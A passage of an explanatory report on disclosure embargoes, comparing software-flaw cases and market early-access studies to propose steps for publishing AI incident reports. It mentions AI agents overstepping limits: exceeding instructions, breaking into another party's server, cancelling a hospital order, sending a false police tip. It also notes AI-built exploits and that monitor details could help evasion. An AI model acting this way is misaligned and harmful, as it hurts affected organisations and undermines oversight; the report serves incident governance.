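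The model and the finding that flaws from paid programmes attracted fewer attacks can both be true. The alerts show what happened with two companies, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, which had reputations to protect and may not have leaked on purpose. The model describes what another company might be tempted to do.

### Heartbleed, 2014

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. It let attackers read protected server memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimates that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable.

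The Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* reports that Google had written a fix by 21 March but didn't tell OpenSSL's developers until 1 April. By then Google had warned some infrastructure companies under embargo, though it refused to name them. CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites, fixed its servers on 31 March, apparently before OpenSSL's developers knew about the flaw. Akamai, a similar company, applied a fix on 4 April. Facebook also knew early, but Amazon's cloud business, Yahoo, Twitter, Cisco and Australia's national response team did not.

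On 3 April, the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently found the same flaw while developing its testing tools. It told only Finland's national cybersecurity centre. In *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*, Eronen (2014) recalls that the centre's staff spent several days preparing to coordinate a response. The centre then told only OpenSSL. A second discovery within two weeks made OpenSSL's developers fear that attackers had found the flaw too, so they disclosed it on 7 April, two days earlier than planned. Some Linux distributors, who package OpenSSL for their users, had only a few hours' notice.

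The secret seems to have been kept reasonably well. SecurityWeek reports that researchers who studied the episode found no evidence of large-scale attacks before publication, although scanning for vulnerable servers began within 22 hours of it. That doesn't rule out small, targeted attacks, which would be much harder to detect.

Companies with advance notice avoided the rush to install the fix, while parts of Yahoo stayed vulnerable for up to 48 hours. All but five of the 100 most visited sites had installed it within a day, and all of the top 500 had done so within two days. Among the top million sites, repairs levelled off after about two weeks, with roughly 3% of encrypted sites still vulnerable. Giving large companies a few days' notice would have done little for these slower sites unless the notice also reached the distributors and hosting companies they relied on.

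Specialists disagreed about whether Google had acted fairly. Willy Susilo, a computer science professor, called Google selfish for telling its "friends" before OpenSSL. Patrick Gray, a security analyst, thought it reasonable for Google to fix its own servers first and said that groups receiving advance notice "always leak like sieves". An unnamed person at a large Linux distributor wanted at least three days' notice, and preferably seven. Each of them had a point, but warning CloudFlare before OpenSSL is hard to defend, because only OpenSSL could release a fix to everybody.

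OpenSSL published rules for early notice that September. The Register (2014) reports that the public would normally learn the date and severity of a coming fix, while makers of operating systems would get the details and the fix itself a few days early if the flaw was serious. Recipients couldn't use their early access in marketing. According to IT World Canada, OpenSSL also refused to sell early notice, and could drop recipients that leaked information or didn't contribute anything useful, such as test results.

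The refusal to sell early notice didn't last. In OpenSSL's *Early access to security issues for support customers?* (2018), the project considered offering early notice to paying customers, as ISC, another software organisation, already did. It worried about vetting companies and managing confidentiality agreements, and wasn't sure that anyone would pay, because serious flaws were rare. OpenSSL's *Security Policy* now allows early notice to organisations with which the project has a commercial relationship. OpenSSL's *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020) warns that each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and that notifying more people takes longer, so the flaw stays secret for longer.

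### Spectre and Meltdown, 2018

Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in computer processors that could let a program read data belonging to other programs. They affected most modern computers and many phones. Project Zero told Intel and two other chip designers, AMD and ARM, on 1 June 2017, and the companies eventually agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. The embargo was long because operating systems, cloud services and browsers all needed changes that worked together.

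The flaws became public six days earlier than planned. Linux developers had to make their changes in public, and outsiders noticed unusually urgent work on an obscure part of the system. The Register published a story on 2 January, and the companies confirmed the flaws the next day, after about seven months of secrecy.

Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some customers about the flaws, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. The Department of Homeland Security learned of them from the public disclosure. Intel said it had meant to brief the government before the planned date, but the news came out first. Some smaller cloud companies also had to catch up, while their larger competitors had fixes ready.

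Lenovo and Alibaba had a practical reason to know, since Lenovo sells computers and Alibaba runs a large cloud service. Critics worried that the Chinese government could have learned of the flaws through them, but nobody produced evidence that it had. The US government had less to repair, though it could have protected its own systems and prepared advice for everyone else. CERT/CC, which also hadn't received early notice, at first advised people to replace their processors, but soon advised them to install updates instead. Because this coordinator was left out, the public got bad advice from a body it had reason to trust.

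Congress questioned the companies about their choices, and the Senate held a hearing in July 2018. In 2019, the Linux developers adopted a formal process for handling undisclosed hardware flaws, with encrypted mailing lists and named contacts at the main companies. That made it easier to find the right people next time, but the companies still decided for themselves when to tell a government.

### Microsoft's partner programme

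Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given security firms details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases the fixes. The firms sign confidentiality agreements and use the time to prepare detection rules, so their customers have some protection while installing the fixes.

In March 2012, Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Within days, attack code appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised data from his own private report in the code, and other details matched material that Microsoft had prepared for its partners. In May, Microsoft named one of those partners, the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, as the source of the leak, expelled it and said that it had tightened its controls. The leak saved attackers the work of analysing the fix while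 many users still hadn't installed it. It didn't end the embargo early, because the code appeared after the fix was out.

The programme came under suspicion again in July 2025, when attackers broke into at least 400 organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which belongs to the programme, told Reuters that members had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attacks on 7 July, a day before it released its first fixes. Those fixes were incomplete, which helped the attacks continue. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China.

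Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked the details, but no public evidence has confirmed a leak. The timing fits either a leak or independent discovery, particularly as a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, so others knew it had an exploitable flaw.

In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had restricted access for members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those members would no longer get sample attack code, and would receive a general written description only when the fix came out. The restriction is a sensible response to the reporting laws, whoever was behind the SharePoint attacks. However, customers of the restricted firms lose some early protection, and members elsewhere could still leak information.

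These cases show that partner programmes can leak, but not how often. Microsoft has shared details of many flaws with its partners since 2008, and an untraced leak looks the same as an independent discovery. Gray's claim that such groups always leak is based on an experienced observer's impression rather than measurement.

### Whether AI has shortened the useful embargo

AI could make an embargo less useful by helping attackers find a secret flaw themselves, or work out an attack from a new fix before users install it.

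Attackers were getting faster before AI could help them much. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that the average time between a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019 to five days for those exploited in 2023. Automation and better-organised criminals probably explain most of that change.

The evidence that AI can turn a published flaw into an attack comes mainly from experiments. In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave an agent built on GPT-4 15 known flaws. It exploited 87% of them with the published description but only 7% without it. The 7% figure is out of date, since newer models such as Mythos can find flaws without a description. In August 2025, the security researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet reported that their system could produce working attacks from published flaws in 10 to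 15 minutes, for about a dollar each.

Developers and finders disagree about disclosure deadlines. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) reported that the company's systems had already found previously unknown flaws in other people's software. OpenAI leaves its timelines open because it expects its systems to find more flaws, and more complex ones that may take longer to fix. But if one company's model can find a flaw, another model may find it too, and then a longer embargo mainly leaves users uninformed. Even without AI models, Codenomicon and Google found Heartbleed within weeks of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for two years.

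Project Zero began a trial of early public notices in July 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw to a supplier, it publishes the supplier's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Companies that build on the product can then prepare to install a fix. The notice also gives attackers a hint about where to look, but it reveals much less than a description of the flaw would.

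This evidence suggests that users have less time to install a fix once it is public, and that plans for a publication date should allow earlier publication if someone else finds the flaw. None of it measures how often attackers using AI find a flaw during its embargo.

### What carries over to AI incidents

In the hospital example, the developer can handle a weakness in the ordering software through ordinary coordinated disclosure, but the same report may contain other material for which an embargo makes less sense.

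| What the report describes | Who can repair it | When the repair is complete | Case for an embargo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw in the ordering software | The software's maker | When customers have installed the fix | Strong, with a deadline |
| A gap in the developer's test network | The developer, and rivals with the same gap | Often within days | Good, but only for a short period |
| A model's tendency to exceed its instructions | The developer, perhaps by retraining | Hard to establish | Weak, unless the details would help someone misuse the model |
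| An order that the agent cancelled | The hospital supplier | When it restores the order | Little, once the supplier knows |

The case in the third row is the least like a software flaw. Retraining a model may make a behaviour rarer without removing it, and no test covers every situation in which it could return. An embargo that lasts "until the model is fixed" may therefore never end. If other people have downloaded the model, its developer can't change their copies.

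In the studies of attacks, full disclosure had a drawback because attackers could use what they learned. The same evidence supports publishing an incident report early if it contains nothing attackers could use.

The Microsoft leak of 2012 mattered because the shared material included a working attack, which a warning to rival developers can usually leave out.

Software flaws and AI incidents also differ in who controls the deadline. The finder of a software flaw is often an outsider who can publish if the supplier stalls, so a deadline of 45 or 90 days puts some pressure on the supplier. After an AI incident, the developer often holds nearly all the evidence and has the most to lose from publication. If it keeps extending its own embargo, no outsider may know enough to object. A developer that wants a software-style embargo should therefore give the report and the publication date to someone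 who can publish without its permission.

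## What early access did in financial markets and official statistics

Studies of software flaws had to infer the effect of early notice from later attacks. The effect is easier to see in financial markets, because trading on early information moves prices, which exchanges record to a fraction of a second. None of the financial research concerns AI incidents, but it measures precisely what happens when some people read a document before others.

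### A survey sold two seconds early

The University of Michigan surveys American households about the economy and publishes the results as an index, which often moves share prices. In 2007, the news company Thomson Reuters bought exclusive rights to distribute it. *Early peek advantage* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) describes a release in three stages. About a dozen high-speed trading clients, each paying over $6,000 a month, got the index at 9:54:58. Other subscribers got it at 9:55:00, and the university posted it on its website at 10:00.

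Hu and colleagues studied 54 releases between January 2009 and June 2013, using trades in futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. In the first second of early access, traders exchanged an average of 2,855 contracts, compared with 87 in a normal second. The price fell by about 0.10% on bad news and rose by about 0.07% on good news. Well over 80% of that movement happened within 200 milliseconds, and the price had stopped moving by the time the other subscribers got the number.

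To check that early access caused this speed, the researchers looked at two similar indices that everyone received at once. They also looked at the Michigan index after July 2013, when Thomson Reuters suspended the early release under pressure from the New York Attorney General. Without early access, prices kept drifting for several seconds after the news came out.

Hu and colleagues argue that the arrangement did other investors little harm. Anyone who stayed out of the market for those two seconds traded at a price that already reflected the news, and lost only the chance to profit from it. They acknowledge that this assumes investors knew about the two seconds. High-speed traders did, because Thomson Reuters advertised the service to them, but the wider public learned of it from news reports in June 2013. Until then, most ordinary investors had no reason to withdraw their waiting orders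 before 9:54:58.

*Tiered Information Disclosure* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examined individual shares on the Nasdaq exchange and found that people who traded during the two seconds made substantial profits. This is consistent with prices settling quickly, since someone still had to take the other side of each trade. Profits in the futures market were probably modest. On an average bad-news day, traders exchanged about 4,600 contracts in the first second, each worth roughly $61,000. Even if the early clients had sold all of them at the old price, they would have gained only about $300,000 in total.

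### Company filings that reached subscribers first

US companies send their filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, which posts them on a public website called EDGAR. In 2014, an SEC contractor was also sending the filings to about forty subscribers for around $15,000 a year each. Subscribers and the public were supposed to get the filings at the same time, but subscribers often got them first.

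*Run EDGAR Run* (Rogers, Skinner and Zechman, 2017) studied filings in which directors, officers and large shareholders report their own trades. An early version covered more than 18,000 filings, according to IR Impact's *Fast traders receive SEC filings ‘10 seconds early’* (2014). Subscribers received most of them before the public did, and prices and trading volumes began to respond about 30 seconds before the public posting. The lead averaged 10 seconds but ranged from nothing to more than a minute. When subscribers had no lead, most of the response came at the moment of posting, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How high-frequency traders get an edge*, so rumours or clever forecasting are unlikely to explain the earlier response to the other filings.

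Jackson, Jiang and Mitts (2014), in *How Quickly Do Markets Learn*, examined the same fault across 140 types of filing. Their main sample was 3,394 filings by listed companies that someone had traded on before they appeared on the website. The delay varied largely at random, so they could compare long and short head starts with little risk that differences between the filings explained the results. Each extra 100 seconds gave early readers the chance to make a further 0.06% to 0.09%.

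Prices took five to six minutes of informed trading to absorb half of the news in a filing, but only a fraction of a second for the Michigan index, probably because a filing takes longer to understand than a single number. An incident report is more like a filing, and a long one may take a day to understand. Early readers could therefore keep their advantage for some time after publication, while everyone else is still reading.

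The long delays also misled the public. When subscribers had access more than 100 seconds before everyone else, 20% to 30% of the price movement after the public posting reversed within four days. Investors were reacting to news that the price already reflected, because they didn't know others had seen it. A developer can prevent the equivalent mistake by stating in the published report who read it earlier, and when.

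Jiang, Mitts and colleagues call the early access inadvertent in *Trading Against the Random Expiration of Private Information*, the later version of the same research. The SEC agreed to end this access after the studies came out.

A public document can also go unread. Levy's *Hidden Mandatory Disclosure* studies notices that some shareholders must file before selling restricted shares. The SEC accepted these on paper and kept them in a reading room in Washington, and private firms sold copies for about $30,000 a year. The market didn't react to the paper notices. When the pandemic closed the room in April 2020, the SEC began posting scans online, and trading volume then rose by roughly 10% in the days after a notice.

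Insiders who filed only on paper had been avoiding losses of about 12% in the year after their sales. That advantage fell to zero once the notices went online. Levy estimates that it had saved them $3.8 billion between 2016 and 2019. Many SEC officials had not known the paper notices existed, or had not been monitoring them. An incident report's head start therefore ends when the people who need the report can be expected to find it, which may be well after the developer uploads it. OpenAI's email to a general government inbox in the Medicare case was similarly easy to miss.

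### British officials and economic statistics

Until 2017, British ministers, their advisers and other officials could see important economic figures up to 24 hours before publication, partly so that ministers could prepare their comments. *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) reports that the number of people who saw gross domestic product (GDP) figures early grew from about 10 in 2006 to about 50 in 2015. More than 100 people had early access to some figures.

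The Office for National Statistics (ONS) ended ministers' early access to its data on 1 July 2017, after reports of suspicious market movements. John Pullinger, the national statistician, wrote that early access was undermining trust, according to Research Professional News' *ONS to stop giving ministers preferential access to official data* (2017).

Kurov and colleagues used the change as a natural experiment, studying the pound's exchange rate against the dollar from 2012 to 2019. They compared each published figure with economists' median forecast and checked whether the pound had started moving in the direction of the surprise before publication. Under the old rules, it had done so for consumer prices, retail sales and industrial production. This early movement began about 30 minutes before publication and made up an average of 42% of the pound's total response. The pound showed no such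 early movement before two private business surveys that also affected it but had no official early readers.

After July 2017, the pound moved about 94% less before ONS figures were published and 32% more at the moment of publication. The total effect on its price stayed roughly the same. The pound took a few seconds longer to adjust, but that delay is minor compared with the benefit of letting everyone see the news at once.

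These results suggest a leak but don't prove one. Skilled forecasting is a less likely explanation, because traders would hardly have lost that skill in July 2017. GDP was an exception, with about 50 early readers but no clear early price movement, so a long list of recipients doesn't always lead to detectable trading. Although officials had the figures for a day, Kurov and colleagues explain that an informed trader does better to wait until the last half hour, because other news could move the price in the meantime.

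They also cite earlier research on the United States, which found a similar drift for nine of 20 market-moving announcements. The drift was stronger for announcements with less secure release procedures. Royal Holloway's *Documenting information leakages* says that Germany's statistics agency stopped giving journalists early access in December 2017, after the Wall Street Journal applied the same method to German data.

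The ONS kept an exception for people who need a figure early "to act or make a decision in the public interest". A few Bank of England staff have qualified when inflation figures were due shortly before an interest-rate decision. The same test would suit AI incidents, since it would give early access to an official deciding whether to disconnect a hospital system but not to a minister preparing for an interview. The ONS also continued to let selected journalists read some figures early in a secure room, but they could not share the information outside the room before publication.

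### What happened when the United States banned selective disclosure

In the 1990s, American companies often gave important news to analysts and large investors before telling the public. Many lawyers thought insider-trading law didn't cover these disclosures. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* explains that those lawyers relied on *Dirks v. SEC*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision that made liability depend on whether the person passing on the information had gained a personal benefit.

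The SEC approved Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD) on 10 August 2000 to end selective disclosure. Its chairman, Arthur Levitt, said in the SEC's *Commission Votes to End Selective Disclosure* (2000) that information was "at the very core of investor confidence". The proposal had drawn more than 6,000 letters, mostly from individual investors, according to the legal summary *SEC Regulation FD*.

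Under the rule, a listed company that intentionally gives material information to market professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, must give it to the public at the same time. If the company discloses such information by accident, it must publish it promptly, normally within 24 hours. The rule doesn't cover disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of confidence or have expressly agreed to keep the information secret.

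*Regulation FD* (Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson, 2013) reviews the research that followed and concludes that the rule removed the advantage some investors and analysts had. Some companies published more, and investors in the average company seem to have been no worse informed. But the total amount of information fell for small companies and high-technology ones. Some analysts and investors also kept private access to managers and could still collect minor details from them that were useful in combination.

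The finding about total information is less certain than the findings about prices. Leuz and Wysocki (2015), in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, warn that studies of disclosure rules often lack an unaffected group for comparison, and that causal evidence is still fairly rare. Regulation FD took effect for American listed companies all at once, in October 2000, while technology shares were collapsing. Some of the silence from technology companies may have been due more to the crash than to the rule.

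### Who gains, and how much anyone learns

Early access can change both who benefits from information and how much information there is. A rule that distributes the benefits more fairly may also reduce the amount of information.

| Early readers | Head start | Who gained | Total information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clients who bought the Michigan index early | Two seconds | The fastest clients | The same, but in the price a few seconds sooner |
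| Subscribers to SEC filings | Seconds to minutes | Subscribers and their clients | The same, but the public misjudged how new it was |
| British officials | Up to 24 hours | Probably traders who obtained leaked figures | Much the same, judging by the price |
| Analysts and large investors before Regulation FD | Varied | The analysts and investors | After the ban, more from some companies, less from small and high-technology ones |

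The university, the SEC and the ONS were going to publish their documents anyway, so early access mostly moved profits from one group to another. Companies that spoke privately to analysts could have said nothing instead.

An incident report that a developer has already committed to publish is like the official statistics, so the public should lose little information if early access to it ends. A voluntary technical note to rivals is more like a company's call to analysts. If the developer had to publish the note when sending it, it might leave out the useful parts or not write the note at all. Koch and colleagues' finding about high-technology companies is a reason to take that risk seriously, though companies talking to investors have different motives from engineers warning each other about a fault.

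Unlike early readers of an inflation figure, early readers of an incident report can also add to it, as OpenAI did by giving METR and Redwood extra transcripts.

Early access may also encourage people to become experts. In *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness*, Jorgensen, Li and Melumad model a company that can choose who receives its disclosures. They find that disclosure to sophisticated investors can make prices more informative than public disclosure, because exclusive access makes expertise more valuable. Outside evaluators might likewise invest more in studying incidents if they expected to see the evidence early. This is a theoretical result about investors, so it justifies at most a trial of early access for evaluators.

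### Early use that leaves no trace

The price studies were possible because early trading leaves a public record. Kurov and colleagues could detect it without knowing who had traded or who had leaked the figures. If a rival developer reads an embargoed incident report and quietly changes its sales pitch, no outsider can see when the change happened or what prompted it. So a lack of visible misuse is much weaker evidence of good behaviour for incident reports than for statistics.

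The British study also used about eight years of monthly releases, each with a published forecast for comparison. AI incident reports are few and irregular, and nobody forecasts what they will contain. A single fall in a developer's share price the day before a report came out would prove very little.

Early repairs also raise fewer fairness concerns than early trades. A trader who sells early on bad news gains at the expense of whoever buys at the old price, but nobody loses anything when the hospital supplier in the earlier example closes the accounts that an agent used. The market evidence is a good guide to commercial uses of a head start, such as winning a competitor's customers, but a poor guide to repairs. Making the supplier wait until everyone else could read the notice would meet a stock exchange's standard of fairness, but it would leave the agent's access open for longer.

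### When the incident report is market news

Securities law can apply directly when an incident matters to investors. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all develop AI models and are publicly traded. In the United States, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A chatbot's false tip to the police would probably not meet that test at a company as large as Alphabet, but an incident that forced the company to withdraw a major product might.

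Regulation FD allows most early access that serves safety. If the developer in the hospital example were listed, it could phone the supplier, because the supplier would not normally be acting as an investor. It could also send its technical note to rivals that had agreed to an embargo. It could call a large shareholder the evening before publication to offer reassurance only if the shareholder had agreed to keep the conversation confidential.

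Recipients who promise to keep a report confidential and then use it to buy or sell shares risk prosecution for insider trading. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that federal officials can't trade on what they learn through their jobs. A developer should therefore record who received a material report and when, and tell recipients that having the report may restrict their trading.

Disclosure deadlines can also conflict with an embargo. A listed company generally has four business days to report a significant event on Form 8-K. *The 8-K Trading Gap* (Cohen, Jackson and Mitts, 2015) examines trading during those days, when the company knows about the event and the public doesn't. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, a company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

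The 2023 rule is about harm to a company's own systems or data, so it fits a listed victim better than a developer whose agent broke into someone else's server. The developer's first notice could lead the victim to conclude that it must make an announcement within days. An embargo can't override that duty, so the developer should ask the victim about it before setting a publication date.

Regulation FD doesn't apply to a developer that has not yet listed, but news of an incident at that developer could still move other companies' share prices. Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so someone who learned early of a serious incident at either developer could trade its investors' shares. Laws against fraud also cover private sales of a company's own shares, including sales by employees.

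A developer preparing to list on a stock exchange must describe material facts and risks in its prospectus, and investors can sue if it leaves them out. Suppose it has told only the victim and a government office about a serious incident, and has promised both to keep it quiet until a repair is ready. If the incident is material, the developer may have to describe it without naming the victim, or postpone the share sale until it can publish.

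## Setting the contents, length and conditions of a head start

Once a developer has identified its possible early readers, it has to decide what to send them, when to publish, and what they may do in the meantime. The eight steps below cover these decisions in order. A coordinator that holds the report can follow the same steps.

American developers can start from the ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026, which cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting an incident. The last three, which National Law Review summarises, work better as a checklist than as a timetable. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want companies to share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", but a company still has to work out how early that is.

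### 1. Sort the incident by continuing danger

How fast everything else has to happen depends on whether anyone is still in danger.

| Danger now | Example | First notices | Embargo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing | The agent still has a working password | Within hours, to anyone who can cut it off | None on anything people need to protect themselves |
| Over at the victim, but possible elsewhere | Other companies run the software that let the agent in | The same day to the victim; within a day or two to those who can protect the others | Until a repair, with a fixed limit |
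| Over | A false message that the recipient has already discarded | The same day | None, beyond the time it takes to write an accurate report |

The hours and days in the table are judgements, and no study shows that slightly different ones would be worse.

A developer could instead sort incidents by how much harm they did. The agencies recommend severity scoring, which helps a company decide how senior the person in charge should be and whether a legal duty might apply. Severity is less useful for deciding how quickly to respond, because an agent that did serious damage last month and has since shut down may be less urgent than one that has done little so far but can still get into a hospital's records.

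Staff should assume the danger is continuing until they have evidence that it isn't. This will cause some false alarms, but a company that wrongly decides an incident is over may not look at it again for weeks. The agencies advise companies to check whether similar agents were involved and to verify the key facts with both people and models from a different family. Participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, MeriTalk reports. Someone on duty therefore needs the authority to classify an incident without waiting for a meeting.

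### 2. Send first notices to the affected parties

The agencies count third parties among those to notify even if they were not the agent's final target. A service whose account the agent used to reach another target should therefore get a notice too.

The notice should give the times, the accounts or systems involved, whether the activity has stopped, what the developer doesn't yet know, and a phone number. It should also ask the recipient to keep its logs. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, notes that Anthropic's false police tip of 18 July went undetected for 72 days. An organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days would have had none left from that day to check. The developer can fill some of that gap by sharing timelines and transcripts with the affected party's own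 responders, as the agencies advise.

The executive mainly objects that the October guidance is written for companies that train or test agents, when none of the known victims was doing either at the time an agent reached it. The executive's security company has a commercial interest in this criticism, but the point is fair. The person who picks up the phone may have no plan for an incident like this, so the notice should include two or three first steps.

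Waiting until the cause is clear would mean fewer corrections, but the recipient would lose days in which it could close accounts or restore data. The developer could reasonably ask a government office to pass on the message if the affected party doesn't answer or might mistake the call for a scam. If the developer can't identify the affected parties, it has to reach them through a public notice, so nobody gets a head start.

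Even a well-informed organisation can miss a message. In 2026 a researcher at the security company GitGuardian found keys to CISA's own cloud systems in a public code repository. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that nine emails went unanswered and that CISA learned of the problem when a reporter asked about it. A developer should therefore phone as well as write, and try someone else if nobody replies within a few hours. In July, CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to acknowledge reports of flaws within two or three business days, which is much too slow if an agent still has a working password.

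The July guide also tells suppliers to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements, which is good advice for AI incidents. People should not have to sign a secrecy agreement to find out that an agent has been in their systems, and they must be free to warn their own customers. The developer can still ask them to withhold details of an unrepaired weakness.

### 3. Match each further recipient to an action

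For every other candidate, staff can try to name what the organisation will do if they tell it today, and by what date. If they can't, the organisation can wait for the public report.

A company could send every report to everyone on a standing list. This is fast and protects the company from accusations of favouritism, but most recipients would have nothing to do after most incidents. Choosing recipients afresh each time produces a shorter list but causes arguments while the incident is under way. The company can avoid both problems by choosing recipients for each incident from a register prepared beforehand.

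Contracts can settle some of this in advance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the NIST workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and each vendor's responsibilities. A testing contractor, for example, could agree to pause its other tests within an hour of a warning.

The same question helps with official recipients. The agencies ask companies to make any legally required reports first, then voluntarily share what they can with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. They want the voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why. These reports can usually come after the warning to a cybersecurity agency.

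### 4. Cut the content to that action

The simplest option is to send everyone the same document. No recipient can then complain that a competitor learned more, and the developer has only one account to correct. But a rival that only needs to check its test network would also learn who the victim was and how to get into the victim's software. Separate documents avoid this, though they can contradict one another as the facts change.

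A workable compromise is to write one core account, which grows into the public report, and a short annex for each action. The rival and the software's maker both get the core account. The rival also gets the annex on the test network, and the maker gets the annex on the weakness.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar split for information about models that developers use internally. The public would get a high-level report with some redactions, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. Some facts could go to the regulators and evaluators first and to the public after a short delay.

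One of the proposal's distinctions applies well to incident reports, though the proposal isn't about them. Describing how a developer trains a model to behave seldom reveals a weakness, but describing a particular monitor or filter can show someone how to get past it. A public incident report can usually be open about the training and hold back the details of the monitor in an annex until the developer has repaired it.

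Another of the proposal's arguments applies less well to incident reports. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could keep some reviews confidential to protect a developer's reputation, because a company with less to fear may let reviewers see more. That can be a fair trade for access to a company's routine practices. After an incident, though, the embarrassing parts are often what the public needs to judge the company. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify what a developer reports. At least one confidential reader should therefore have both versions and be free to say publicly if the two conflict.

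The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a simple way to mark who may see each document. It comes from FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, whose *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* describes four labels that limit how recipients may share a document. One label has a stricter variant. The definitions below follow the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) and, for the last two labels, Serbia's Office for IT and eGovernment's *TLP (Traffic Light Protocol)*.

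| Label | Who may see the document | A suitable use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TLP:RED | Only those in the original exchange | A call about an agent that is still active |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A technical note to a rival |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus clients who need to know | A warning to a security firm with customers to protect |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | An agency's alert to all hospital suppliers |
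| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The public report |

It is easy to choose the wrong amber label. A security firm that receives a warning marked AMBER+STRICT can't pass it to the customers it is supposed to protect, while a rival that receives a note marked AMBER could send it to its own clients.

CISA points out that TLP is not legally binding. Its labels also don't set an end date or limit how recipients use a document. A rival could keep an AMBER+STRICT note inside the company and still use it to improve a sales pitch. The developer should state on each document its permitted purpose and when the embargo ends, and put these terms in a contract if it wants to enforce them.

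### 5. Fix a publication date

A fixed publication date lets recipients plan, but it may arrive before the weakness is repaired. An embargo that lasts until the repair is ready matches the period of danger more closely, but it may never end. The developer can combine the two by publishing on the fixed date or when the repair is ready, whichever comes first. If the weakness is still unrepaired on the fixed date, the developer can publish everything except the details that would help an attacker.

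A head start should last as long as the slowest necessary action takes. If the software's maker needs ten days to release a fix and every other recipient needs two, the details of the weakness can stay secret for ten days, but the rest of the report need not be held back for more than two. A standard period for every incident would reduce arguments over timing, as it does for software flaws, but it would give most recipients far more time than they could use. Legal deadlines may force earlier publication.

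A longer embargo gives recipients more chances to leak. Suppose that each of *n* recipients has the same probability *q* of leaking on any one day, and that no recipient's behaviour affects another's. The chance that one recipient keeps the secret for one day is 1 − *q*. For all of them to keep it for *T* days, that has to happen *nT* times in a row. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

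1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nT*)

The table uses a daily probability of 0.001, or one in a thousand.

| Recipients | 7 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| 10 | 7% | 14% | 26% |
| 50 | 30% | 53% | 78% |
| 100 | 50% | 78% | 95% |

The risk of a leak depends on the number of recipients multiplied by the number of days, so halving either one reduces the risk by the same amount. For ten recipients over 30 days, either change cuts the risk from 26% to 14%. For 100 recipients over the same period, it cuts the risk only from 95% to 78%. To keep the risk below 10%, that product can't exceed 105, which allows 15 recipients for a week or three for five weeks.

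The figure of one in a thousand is an assumption, since the known leaks of software flaws don't show how often recipients leak. With ten recipients, the chance of a leak over 30 days would be about 3% if the true figure were a tenth as large, and 95% if it were ten times as large. A developer can use the formula to help compare two plans, but not to predict whether either will leak.

Real leaks are not independent either, because a reporter who hears a rumour may phone every recipient on the same afternoon. If leaks tend to happen together, the formula overstates the chance of at least one. It understates that chance if the developer counts organisations instead of people, because a company that briefs 20 employees may be closer to 20 recipients than to one. The daily risk may also rise as publication approaches and more people start preparing statements.

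### 6. List the events that end the embargo early

The developer should agree with recipients, before sending them anything, on what will end the embargo before the planned date. Three events should be on the list:

- Embargoed information reaches someone outside the agreed group.
- Someone is using the weakness, or an agent is causing the same harm elsewhere.
- A person with no access to the report discovers the incident or the weakness.

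An automatic rule for publishing after a leak is quick, and it prevents a developer from persuading itself that the leak is too small to count. But a false rumour could force the developer to publish instructions for an attack. A developer that decides case by case can avoid that mistake, but it has an interest in waiting. Different parts of the report can follow different rules. Advice that helps people protect themselves should come out automatically, while details of an unrepaired weakness should come out only if attackers already have them or defenders can't act without them.

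The release should also match what has become known. If a reporter learns only that an incident happened, the developer can confirm the basic facts that day and keep the weakness secret. Once a researcher has published the weakness, continuing to withhold it mostly keeps defenders uninformed.

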